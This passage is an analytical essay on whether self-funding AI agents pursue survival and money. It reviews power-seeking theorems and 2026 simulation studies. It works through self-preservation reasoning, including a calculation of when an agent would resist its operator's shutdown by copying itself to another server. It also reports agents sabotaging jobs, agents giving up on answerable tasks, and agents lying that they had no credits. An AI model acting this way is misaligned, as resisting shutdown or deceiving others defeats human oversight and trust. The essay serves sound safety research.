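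Their theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at some point returns more. If the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare the resources to start, at least one of its best plans takes new resources from there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, all of its best plans do. The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region could matter to it.

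The translator fits this description. It cares about the archives but not about its clients' documents. A summary that sells for $5 and uses $2 of tokens is a cheap lunch, since clients pay when they order. If money buys more translation, every optimal plan includes selling summaries. The same is true if the goal is to compute digits of pi instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The result depends mainly on the condition that extra resources are useful, which the theorems assume.

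Survival hardly appears in the model. In its main example, the Bit Universe, the agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy and use a unit to flip another bit from 0 to 1. If the agent does not care about one region and wants as many 1s as possible in the others, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in that region. But it needs energy only to flip bits, and it could sit idle forever without using any. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can represent an agent's death only crudely, by a rule that leaves it with no effective actions once certain regions enter certain states.

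An empty balance could trigger such a rule. If the server and the nightly translation were free, the translator would have no use for money and no need for clients. If they cost $10 a day, its $100 lasts ten days. A translation that takes eight days still needs no income, but one that takes thirty needs another $200. A running cost therefore makes money useful for many more goals, but only for those that take longer to achieve than the reserves last.

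### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask for how many possible goals an agent would do best to stay running. They use Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's final goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave.

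There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues take any one of them and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, an agent might be able to settle permanently into translating, selling summaries or being shut down, with rewards of 5, 4 and 0 to distribute among the three. If it maximizes average reward over an endless future, it settles in the state with the 5. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible arrangements, and in the other four the agent does best to stay running. With a hundred activities to choose from besides shutdown, and a different reward for each state, shutdown would be best in only one of every 101 arrangements.

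For any starting set of rewards, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown, provided there is another state in which the agent can stay. Turner and colleagues apply this result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but dropping its score. Most reward functions make it best for the player not to die at once, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the minimum share of shuffles that favour ending up elsewhere from half to three-quarters for one small environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours immediate death in Pac-Man.

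Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s*, as a measure of how well an agent could pursue a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later, and *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward it could collect from *s* if its reward function were *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change where it already is, averages over reward functions, and converts the total into reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has power ½, the average reward of the shutdown state. An agent that can choose between two permanent states gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages ⅔. Each further option adds less power. With ten permanent states to choose from, power is 0.91, and an eleventh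 adds less than 0.01.

The result about shutdown holds for agents that care about their average reward over an endless future. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, and if rewards are random, shutting down is as likely to be its best move as any other. Another result by Turner and colleagues covers every γ, but it requires exact symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.

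Their agent can also keep doing any activity without paying for it. Suppose instead that the translator must sell summaries every second day to pay for translating on the days between. It can then translate only half the time, which gives it the average of the numbers for translating and selling. Shutdown is still best in the two cases where it has the 5. It is now also best when translating has the 5, shutdown the 4 and selling the 0, because splitting its time gives the agent an average of only 2.5. That makes three cases out of six.

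A running cost has a mixed effect on the argument for survival. It makes inaction fatal, but it also makes staying in operation expensive, and for some goals too expensive. For agents whose goals make survival worthwhile, it strengthens the case for earning money, because a self-funding agent has to find clients to stay running, while an agent with no bills can do so by avoiding whatever would shut it down.

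### Why random goals need not favour survival

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from similar ignorance about goals and finds no general bias towards survival. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible world a random score for how well it satisfies her desires. Every world has the same average score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and the scores are independent. In any single decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that favours staying on, an equally probable set favours shutdown by the same margin.

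The two counts differ because Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a single state with a single reward, whereas Gallow's worlds are whole futures, including what happens after Sia shuts down. If the archive translator became insolvent, the town might hire a person to finish the job or let the papers rot, and an agent could care which happened.

Gallow does find three biases in what Sia chooses: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards having more choices later. The third bears on survival, since an agent that has stopped running makes no more choices. But Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws on Gallow's work to point out that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. For example, the translator may still have choices to make next month whether it has saved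 $100 or $200. The second $100 mainly makes it more likely to still be running then, so Gallow's bias gives little reason to expect it to save the extra money.

Like *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Gallow disputes the inference from what is useful to what agents will pursue. He argues that pursuing something useful can mean giving up something the agent values more. Being a billionaire might help him, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Survival can involve the same trade-off. If the translator had to spend 29 days of every month writing summaries, it might do better to use up its reserves on translation and then stop running.

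Gallow's assumptions are open to question because similar worlds usually matter to an agent in similar ways. If it values a future with 1,000 translated pages, it will probably value one with 1,001. Gallow told critics that his way of spreading probability over desires was the right place to object, and asked what they would use instead. For an agent with an assigned task, a reasonable alternative is to start from the task and ask how a trained model is likely to understand it. The argument from a future goal to staying solvent then applies directly, without choosing desires at random. Gallow's result therefore counts more against convergence across all conceivable goals than against convergence across the goals people give to agents.

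Thorstad similarly objects that shuffling rewards shows what might happen if designers chose goals blindly, which they do not. He mainly disputes the much stronger claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the theorems do not establish this, in part because an agent can want to keep its options open without being willing to do anything to keep them open. An agent that cared about people might also reject harmful plans no matter how many were available.

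One of his objections applies even to the modest claim about shutdown. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the argument could reply that an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same, but they would then have to give up counting each state separately, which their argument about shutdown relies on. If they instead accept the conclusion, designers have an easy way to make an agent retire. A self-funding agent would have a Dreamland if its host offered insolvent programs a free sleep mode with many internal states, but it is hard to believe that adding such states would make insolvency attractive.

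Turner has since become sceptical of his own early work. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training, since reward shapes a system's behaviour but the trained system need not seek reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already moved beyond optimal policies to a wider range of decision rules, including choices that depend on learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies Turner's caution to all of these theorems, including one by Krakovna and Kramar about learned goals, and treats whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question.

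### When staying in operation means more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the argument that does not depend on rewards in a particular kind of environment. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent has preferences but that nobody knows which outcomes it prefers.

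Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. When an agent with random goals chooses between two positions, it may be at least as likely to pick the more powerful one as the other, strictly more likely to do so, or practically certain to do so. If one position offers every lottery that the other does and some besides, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, the choice is practically certain, and the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival usually qualifies, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and he reasons that a surviving agent could obtain roughly the same one by doing nothing.

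A self-funding agent has to work to survive. If it earns enough to continue, it can still stop later, but it cannot undo the summaries it has sold. Only an agent that lets its balance run out can stop without ever having dealt with clients. This difference doesn't matter if outcomes are defined only by the state of the archives, and survival again means more power. But if outcomes also include what happens to clients, each choice leaves open some outcomes that the other rules out, so comparing the two sets of outcomes no longer settles which to choose. A gift of money doesn't raise this problem, as long as the agent is free to leave it unspent. Tarsney's results therefore support accepting money more strongly than working for it.

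Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position because it can avoid that outcome with certainty, rather than about 92% of the time. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second because it has a 25% chance of getting it, rather than 11%.

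The same problem arises when the translator has to choose between keeping its $100 and buying the $60 tool. It may keep the cash if it mainly wants to avoid leaving the archives half translated, but it may need the tool if it cares only about finishing a very long translation. Both choices are instrumental, so knowing that the agent wants power isn't enough to predict which one it will make.

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. He thinks it may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI agent running a small business is in such a world. It is easier to predict that the agent will want to stay solvent than how much it will save, invest or risk.

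### Short tasks and indifference to being switched off

Suppose the translator's only job is to translate one letter today, and it has already paid today's bill. Like the agent that only has to send one email, it has no later actions to protect. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so improving itself or gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Turner and colleagues' result about average reward does not apply to such an agent, because a reward that ends after one day does not affect an average over infinite time. Once the letter is finished, the agent has no reason either to pay the next bill or to make sure it stops running.

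Even a short task can give an agent a reason to earn money. If the translator has $5 left and needs two days, it has to find another $5 by morning. Tasks can also take longer than they first appear to. An agent told to be as certain as possible that the letter is correct could keep checking it for as long as it can pay for tokens.

An agent that places no value on its own existence can still have instrumental reasons to survive. Its designers could make it indifferent in a stronger sense by giving it a goal under which being switched off scores exactly as highly as continuing to run. Such an agent has no reason to resist being switched off, but it may still have reason to avoid insolvency if the equal score applies only when its operator switches it off.

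### Insolvency and the operator's decision

Insolvency and shutdown by an operator both leave an agent's task, such as a translation, unfinished. A simple model can represent both as states the agent cannot leave. For such states, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But a reason to avoid insolvency is not always a reason to resist shutdown, because preventing each takes different actions with different risks.

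Suppose that staying in operation would let the translator finish another 100 pages. To stay solvent it must spend time on clients that would otherwise have produced 20 pages, so earning is worth a net 80. To resist its operator, it would have to copy itself to another server. If the attempt fails, the operator shuts it down anyway and throws away 50 finished pages. With a 10% chance of success, the expected result of resisting is

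$$0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 50 = -35 \text{ pages.}$$

The agent should earn money and accept shutdown unless its chance of resisting successfully is above one in three, in which case the same goal gives it reason to resist. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of what it would do with better access. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion about trade, which their agent prefers only while it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force or other means.

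An agent's reasons for self-preservation also depend on the content of its goal. An agent might want to translate the archives only for as long as the town wants the work done. It has reason to avoid insolvency, because running out of money while the town still wants the translation would mean failing. But it has no reason to resist the town's clerk switching it off because the town has changed its mind, even if resistance would be easy, since it would have nothing left to achieve. An agent that wants the archives translated whatever the town thinks has reason both to avoid insolvency and to resist the clerk. The two agents could run the same business and keep the same reserves, so careful budgeting does not show which kind an operator has.

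The two threats are harder to separate when the operator controls the money. An operator can stop an agent by cutting its budget only if the agent has no other funds. A translation agent that has saved $1,000 from its own sales would run for another hundred days after the cut, even if it hadn't planned to. If the operator instead tries to withdraw the $1,000, protecting the balance would mean resisting the operator. An operator who wants dependable control needs a way to stop the agent regardless of how much money it has.

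### Selection among agents

The selection argument, unlike the earlier ones, does not depend on what an agent wants. The economists Armen Alchian, in 1950, and Milton Friedman, in 1953, considered whether competition, by removing firms that lose money, makes the rest behave as if they maximised profit. Friedman concluded that economists could largely assume profit maximisation because it roughly summarises the conditions for survival. Alchian, more cautiously, held that a firm need only do better than its rivals to survive.

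Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested this reasoning in a mathematical model and reached the opposite conclusion. A firm in their model has capital and uncertain earnings, and it fails when its capital reaches zero. Its manager decides how much risk to take and how much to pay out to investors. A profit maximiser is a manager who maximises the expected total of payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

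Such a manager eventually stops saving, because each dollar kept in the firm is a dollar not paid out, and returns on extra capital decline as the firm grows. The best policy is to pay out nothing until capital reaches a certain level and then to pay out everything above it, so capital never exceeds that level. Each time the firm reaches it, there is some chance that a run of losses will reduce its capital to zero, and given unlimited time this is practically certain to happen. If a manager always pays out less than the firm earns on average, capital can keep growing, and the firm has some chance of surviving forever.

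The translator's payouts are the money it spends on its final goal. In the worked example, one version of the translator gains $10 on 55% of days and loses $10 on the rest, for an average gain of $1 a day. It starts with $100 and can spend spare money on extra translation.

| Rule for spending on extra translation | Chance of running indefinitely |
|---|---|
| Spend everything above $100 | 0% |
| Spend 50 cents every day | about 65% |
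| Spend nothing | 87% |

An agent that follows the first rule lasts about 250 days on average and spends about $350 on extra translation in that time, or nearly $1.40 a day. If translating pages sooner is valuable enough compared with translating them later, this rule serves the agent's goal better than spending 50 cents a day. The agent most likely to survive spends nothing on extra translation.

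An agent that values survival only as a means to another goal therefore has a limited reason to survive, because at some point it does better to spend its next dollar on the goal than on safety. Selection has no such limit, so over a long period it favours agents that save more than their goals justify. In Dutta and Radner's model, if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically none of the firms left after a long time maximise profit, even if new firms keep arriving.

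That result depends on who gets money to start with. If investors fund only firms that offer the highest possible return, every firm maximises profit, so there are no cautious firms to survive. Operators who launch only agents with the highest expected earnings would have a similar effect. Other models of competition give different answers. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that market selection does favour profit-maximising firms. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm with market power can outlast profit maximisers by giving up some of its own profit to cost them more. Selection can therefore favour saving, earning or harming rivals, depending on which agents get funded and how they compete.

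Agents with short tasks finish and stop, so those still running after a year will mostly have open-ended goals, even if operators assigned very few of them. If operators also switch off any agent they notice causing trouble, the remaining agents will include both those that cooperate and those whose misbehaviour nobody has noticed.

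## The Energy Society: choosing work when thinking costs energy

An agent that pays by the token spends money even while it decides what to do, a cost that the theorems about instrumental goals leave out. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) models this cost in a simulation where each agent has a balance of energy. Agents use energy with every token they generate, earn more by answering exam questions, and stop when they run out.

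Hansen and colleagues tell every agent that its primary motivation is to stay active, and then give it a goal measured in energy. The simulation can therefore show how well small language models survive when told to, but not whether an agent would work out for itself that it needs to survive.

### How a round works

The five agents run on five open models, all small enough to run on the researchers' own machines: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each run lasts up to 30 rounds. Every setting has five runs and uses the same five random sequences of jobs (seeds).

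A round offers twelve jobs: four easy ones worth 200 energy each, four medium ones worth 500 and four hard ones worth 800. Each job is a multiple-choice question, and its difficulty reflects how often ten leading models got it right. A wrong answer earns nothing. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward.

Each round begins with a discussion in which each agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself. Each agent then decides privately whether to attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or idle, which uses 10 units of energy. Agents that chose a job then see the answer options and reply. All agents remember their own last ten rounds and can see the others' energy balances and recent results. An agent that has run out of energy can restart only if another agent donates some to it.

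Discussing, deciding and answering all use tokens, and the energy cost is

$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens the agent generates, *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *k* is 0.015 and α is 0.5. With α at 0.5, the price of a token rises with the square root of size. A size-4 model pays 0.03 energy per token and a size-9 model pays 0.045.

### What a job is worth

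Suppose an easy job takes 3,000 tokens to answer and the agent has an even chance of getting it right, so the reward is worth 100 on average. The size-9 model uses 0.015 × 3,000 × 3 = 135 energy and loses 35 on average. It should idle instead, which would lose only 10. The size-4 model uses 90 and gains 10 on average, so it should accept. This is the same calculation as the archive translator's reservation price, with a chance of failure added. The tokens already used for discussion and deciding don't affect the choice, because the agent can't get them back.

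The idle charge makes some jobs worth taking even when they lose energy on average. At 3,000 tokens, the size-9 model should accept an easy job if its chance of success is above 62.5%, and the size-4 model if its chance is above 40%. For a hard job that also takes 3,000 tokens, the size-9 model needs only about a 16% chance. If a hard question has ten options, a blind guess earns 80 on average and uses very little energy, so an agent that weighed energy use against reward well would sometimes barely think before answering.

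### Which models stayed in operation

Hansen and colleagues ran every setting with two goals. In the competitive version, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version it was to maximise the total energy of all agents. The table lists the competitive result before the cooperative one. Rounds and earnings come from the standard setting, while the share of hard jobs combines all the experiments.

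| Model | Rounds active (of 30) | Energy earned per unit spent | Share of attempts on hard jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 30.0 / 23.8 | 1.39 / 0.71 | 58% / 62% |
| Nemotron 4B | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.13 / 0.91 | 28% / 46% |
| Qwen 4B | 30.0 / 28.8 | 1.42 / 0.86 | 22% / 29% |
| Qwen 8B | 14.0 / 19.2 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 57% / 49% |
| Qwen 9B | 5.2 / 10.4 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 16% / 9% |

In the competitive version, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, and the two larger ones ran out of energy in every run. Qwen 9B spent about 451 energy a round. An easy job earns 200, so easy jobs could not have kept it running even if it had answered every one correctly. Across the competitive experiments, 47% of the jobs it attempted were easy.

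Agents rarely refused work. The small models idled in at most 1% of their competitive turns, Qwen 8B in 10% and Qwen 9B in 14%. Idling also saved less energy than the charge of 10 suggests, because an idle agent still spends energy on the discussion and on deciding to idle.

### Did the agents respond to the price of thinking?

To see how much of the larger models' trouble came from the formula for energy use per token, Hansen and colleagues set α to zero, so that every model used 0.015 energy per token. No agent ran out of energy in either version, and every model gained more than it used. But this change also halved the rate for the small models, so the test doesn't separate the effect of equal rates from the effect of lower rates for every model.

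Dividing each model's energy use by its token price gives a rough count of the tokens it generated per round. These are the competitive figures:

| Model | Fall in token price | Tokens per round before | Tokens per round after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 50% | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron 4B | 50% | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen 4B | 50% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen 8B | 65% | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen 9B | 67% | 10,000 | 10,200 |

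The agents' instructions include their cost per token, but the agents did about the same amount of thinking whether tokens were expensive or cheap. The small models seem to have survived because they normally generate fewer tokens, not because they economised. This is closer to selection than to reasoning about survival, since the models whose usual behaviour was expensive under the price formula stopped running and the others continued.

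Hansen and colleagues suggest that larger models intrinsically tend to generate more tokens. The comparison between Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, which belong to the same generation, is consistent with this. But both of the larger models are Qwen models, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

Choosing better jobs would not have been enough to save Qwen 9B. In the competitive runs with cheap tokens, it answered 56% of medium jobs and 34% of hard ones correctly. At those rates, a medium job earns 280 energy on average and a hard one 272, or less if other agents take a share. To break even at its normal token price, it would have had to cut its use by almost 40%, to about 6,200 tokens a round, without getting more answers wrong.

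### Discussion, memory and scarcity

Discussion used a lot of energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed it, Qwen 9B's energy use in the competitive version fell from 451 to 222 units a round, and the model lasted 15.6 rounds instead of 5.2. Qwen 8B lasted 27.2 rounds instead of 14. In the cooperative version, all five models earned more per unit of energy without discussion.

Discussion was supposed to keep agents from choosing the same job. Without it, collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per competitive run, which Hansen and colleagues take as evidence that agents use discussion to coordinate. But part of the rise comes from having more agents still running. In the runs where tokens used little energy, all five agents kept going and held a discussion every round, yet there were 19.2 collisions. Five agents picking at random from twelve jobs would collide about 21 times in 30 rounds. Discussion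 therefore looks to have improved coordination only slightly for the energy it used.

Without discussion, agents also became more cautious. Hard jobs fell from 38% of competitive attempts to 20%, although the agents had more energy to spare. Perhaps the discussion worked as a planning step that made hard jobs seem more manageable.

Removing memory had the opposite effect, raising the share of hard jobs to 57%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents use memory to calibrate risk. Memory made the agents more cautious, but it is unclear whether it helped them choose better. In both versions, four of the five models earned slightly more per unit of energy without memory, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Results were also less predictable without memory. In the competitive version, Gemma ran out of energy in one run and Qwen 8B survived one, neither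 of which had happened in the standard setting.

Cutting the number of jobs from twelve to six did little harm to the small models, which still lasted every competitive round. In the cooperative version, Nemotron and Qwen 4B went from losing energy to earning about 1.3 units for each one they spent. They took more hard jobs, solved more of them, and spent less energy on deciding. The energy Qwen 4B spent on deciding fell from 74 units a round to 42. Six jobs are enough for five agents, so this was a mild test of scarcity.

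### Donations and sabotage

No agent donated in the standard competitive runs. With the cooperative goal, Gemma spent 29% of its turns donating, and almost all donations went to Qwen 8B and Qwen 9B, which together received 59 over five runs. The recipients lasted longer, but Gemma ran out of energy in two of the five runs and Qwen 4B in one. Donations stopped when tokens used so little energy that every agent kept running, so agents seem to have donated to restart one another rather than to even out balances.

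Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the donors judged that capacity badly. A donation only moves energy within the group, but Qwen 9B earned just 36 energy for every 100 it spent, so the group was about 64 worse off once it had used a donation of 100. The donors could have noticed this, since they saw the recipients' recent results.

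By the same arithmetic, Qwen 9B would have served the cooperative goal best by giving its energy away and stopping, but it never donated in these runs. An agent whose only goal is to increase the group's total has an instrumental reason to keep running only while it earns more than it uses. Qwen 9B may have failed to recognize that it was using more than it earned, or it may have followed its instruction to survive. It is impossible to tell which from this experiment, because every version includes that instruction.

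The reason some donors ran out of energy is equally unclear. They may have accepted the risk for the group's sake, despite being told to survive, or underestimated how much energy they would need for the next round.

In a further experiment, an agent could spend 10 energy to make one job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen 8B did so, four times, all in the competitive version. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's turn and its goal was to have more energy, not more than its rivals. Unlike the richer agent in a price war, it had little to gain from driving another agent out. Agents could compete with fewer resources by giving advice. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward, and some asked for donations.

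### Larger models also misjudge their costs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had similar problems estimating what a task would require. They recorded complete attempts at puzzles, searches, coding problems and warehouse management. They then replayed each attempt to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more it would need to finish, or whether the task was now impossible. For every model and type of task, estimates were too low more often than too high.

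The models were also slow to predict failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever the model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' judgements are therefore of some use in deciding when to quit, but the models don't act on them without an added stopping rule.

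In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 coding problems before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and the predictions were again too low. Models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

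An agent whose estimates of token use are consistently too low accepts too much work. In the earlier example, the size-4 model takes the easy job because its estimate is 3,000 tokens. If the job takes 4,000, it uses 120 units of energy and loses 20 on average, so the model should have idled.

### Stopping when no answer exists

In *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), each of 304 tasks comes with a budget and a list of prices. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, deep research 260 and asking a person 520. If *C* is the total cost, *B* the budget, *R* the reward for a correct answer and λ the weight on cost, the value of an attempt is

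$$U = \begin{cases} R-\lambda C & \text{if the answer is correct and } C\le B\\ -\lambda C & \text{if it is wrong and } C\le B\\ -\infty & \text{if } C>B. \end{cases}$$

An agent that overspends gets the worst possible result by this measure, but the only consequence is that it fails the task. Nothing carries over to the next task, so these agents are not under survival pressure.

Ten of the tasks rest on a false premise. The agent should look at the evidence, say that it does not support an answer, and stop. Wu and colleagues combine the results for these ten with those for 72 tasks that a cheap search can solve, but the totals still limit how many of the ten each agent could have handled correctly. Among the agents that paid from the price list, Claude Sonnet succeeded on six of the 82 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on five and GPT-5.4 on four, so each agent's total is also the most false-premise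 tasks it could have handled correctly. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Opus 4.8, succeeded on 96% of the 82, so it must have handled at least seven of the ten correctly. However, it worked under a different price list and its score did not depend on what it spent, so its result shows that it can recognise an unanswerable question but does not show that cost made it stop.

The agents that paid from the list often gave up on tasks that had an answer. Gemini reported insufficient evidence on 59% of the answerable tasks and GPT-5.4 on 47%. GPT-5.4 rarely bought deep research even when it could afford it. The 115 tasks that required deep research would have cost about 322 units in total. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, and it bought the research zero, one and three times respectively. With a larger budget, Gemini made the opposite mistake and bought deep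 research on 19% of the tasks that a cheap search could solve.

GPT-5.4 used the least energy per task, 97 units on average, but it solved so few tasks that it used about 2,500 units per success. Sonnet used 207 units per task and about 860 per success. Low energy use can therefore come from giving up too early as well as from choosing work carefully.

### Agentic disengagement

Giving up can also be the right decision. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, uses the term "agentic disengagement" for agents withdrawing from difficult tasks when incentives are misaligned. Ruan proposes a supervising agent that would monitor an agent marketplace and adjust incentives to prevent this, but gives no data on how often agents disengage.

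One such misalignment is a reward smaller than the energy the work uses. An agent that disengages for this reason is like the archive translator refusing a job that pays too little, and the buyer can fix it by paying more. For example, the size-9 model should turn down the easy job at 200 energy but accept it at anything above 250.

The Energy Society offers little evidence that agents disengage because thinking uses energy. Qwen 9B mostly avoided hard jobs, even though they paid four times as much as easy ones. Qwen 8B faced almost the same token price and chose hard jobs more than half the time when competing, so the difference seems to come from the models rather than the token price.

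The online post *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* gives a clearer example of giving up. A model abandoned tasks earlier as they became longer and harder. Telling it that progress could earn partial credit turned many of the abandoned runs into real attempts, although none of them finished. The model responded to the reward, but the experiment did not test whether it was weighing that reward against the cost of its tokens. It might have learned to stop early from training that penalised long answers, for example. Changing the price of tokens while keeping the task and reward the same would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model gives up because of cost, it should return to the task when tokens become cheaper, whereas a trained habit of stopping early should persist.

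## Six-agent worlds: loans, promises and votes when energy can run out

Zhang and Shang (August 2026) built small worlds in which agents can run out of energy, and prescribed no social or economic strategy. They then repeated some of these worlds with the word "survive" removed from the instructions, whereas Hansen and colleagues had told every agent to stay active.

Each world lasts 25 days and has six agents, which run on either GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents can send messages, give one another energy and hold elections. In 24 worlds they can also earn energy by solving security puzzles, but there are too few puzzles for everyone. One further world has no work that earns energy.

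### The energy budget

An agent starts with 38 units of energy. From one day to the next, its balance changes as follows:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t - 3 - 0.08\,n_t + R_t + G^{\text{in}}_t - G^{\text{out}}_t$$

*E* is the agent's energy on day *t*. The 3 is the energy the agent loses each day, whatever it does. Each of its *n* calls to the language model uses 0.08. *R* is the energy it gains from puzzles, which yield 14, 22 or 34 depending on difficulty. The last two terms are the energy it receives from other agents and the energy it gives away. An agent stops if it doesn't have enough energy to cover the daily loss.

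Thinking uses little energy here compared with the Energy Society. It takes more than 37 calls to use as much energy as the daily charge, so an agent can't survive for long by doing nothing. Even if it made no calls at all, its starting energy would cover only twelve daily charges. An agent that makes ten calls a day uses 3.8 units a day, so its starting energy lasts ten days. It needs another 57 units to reach the end. Solving two hard puzzles would provide enough, while four easy ones would fall just short.

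Few agents earned that much. The 72 agents in the 12 main worlds earned 944 units in total, an average of about 13 each, which is less than the reward for one easy puzzle. Their earnings covered about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 units they were charged, and most of the rest came out of starting energy. Sharing energy could not have kept all 72 agents running for 25 days, because the daily charges alone would have come to 5,400 units, far more than their starting energy and earnings combined.

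Most of these agents were living on savings rather than funding themselves through a workable business. A gift from one agent to another mainly affected which of them stopped first.

### Gifts and loans

In the world without paid work, agents talked and made collective decisions about supplies, but they gave each other little or nothing. In the 12 main worlds, they made 86 transfers. The difference may be because an agent that cannot earn cannot repay a gift, but a single world is weak evidence for this. In the Energy Society's standard runs, by contrast, agents donated only when their goal was cooperative.

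Of the 86 transfers, 34 went to agents with low balances, and 32 of those raised the recipient's balance above the next daily charge. This was easy to achieve, because a gift of 3 units always covers one charge, but it does show that agents rarely wasted energy on gifts too small to help. The other 52 transfers went to agents in no immediate danger.

Lending to another agent can benefit the lender. Suppose an agent has 1 unit left and a place on tomorrow's puzzles. A loan of 3 units lets it cover tonight's charge and make one more attempt at a reward of 22. If the lender asks for 4 units back, it gains on average as long as borrowers repay more than three-quarters of such loans. A lender may also want the borrower's vote, or expect help when its own balance runs low.

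Zhang and Shang found 20 loans across all their worlds. They counted a loan only if the agents had talked about a debt and energy then flowed back within a day. The count leaves out loans that were repaid late or never repaid, so it can't be used to judge how risky lending was.

Giving to agents in trouble also gives agents a reason to fake trouble, whereas a seller short of money has reason to hide it from buyers. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. The agents can die when their energy runs out, and the rules forbid deception. Some agents nevertheless told one neighbour after another that they had no credits left and would shut down, although the ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 in a town of mixed models, 4 in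 the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude town recorded no theft or violence and all ten of its agents survived, so these pleas were not a last resort.

### Votes in exchange for work

Zhang and Shang mainly compare worlds that differ in who controls the puzzles. In the Allocator worlds, agents elect a leader who assigns the scarce places, and the software carries out the leader's decision. In the Figurehead worlds, agents hold the same elections, but the winner cannot assign anything.

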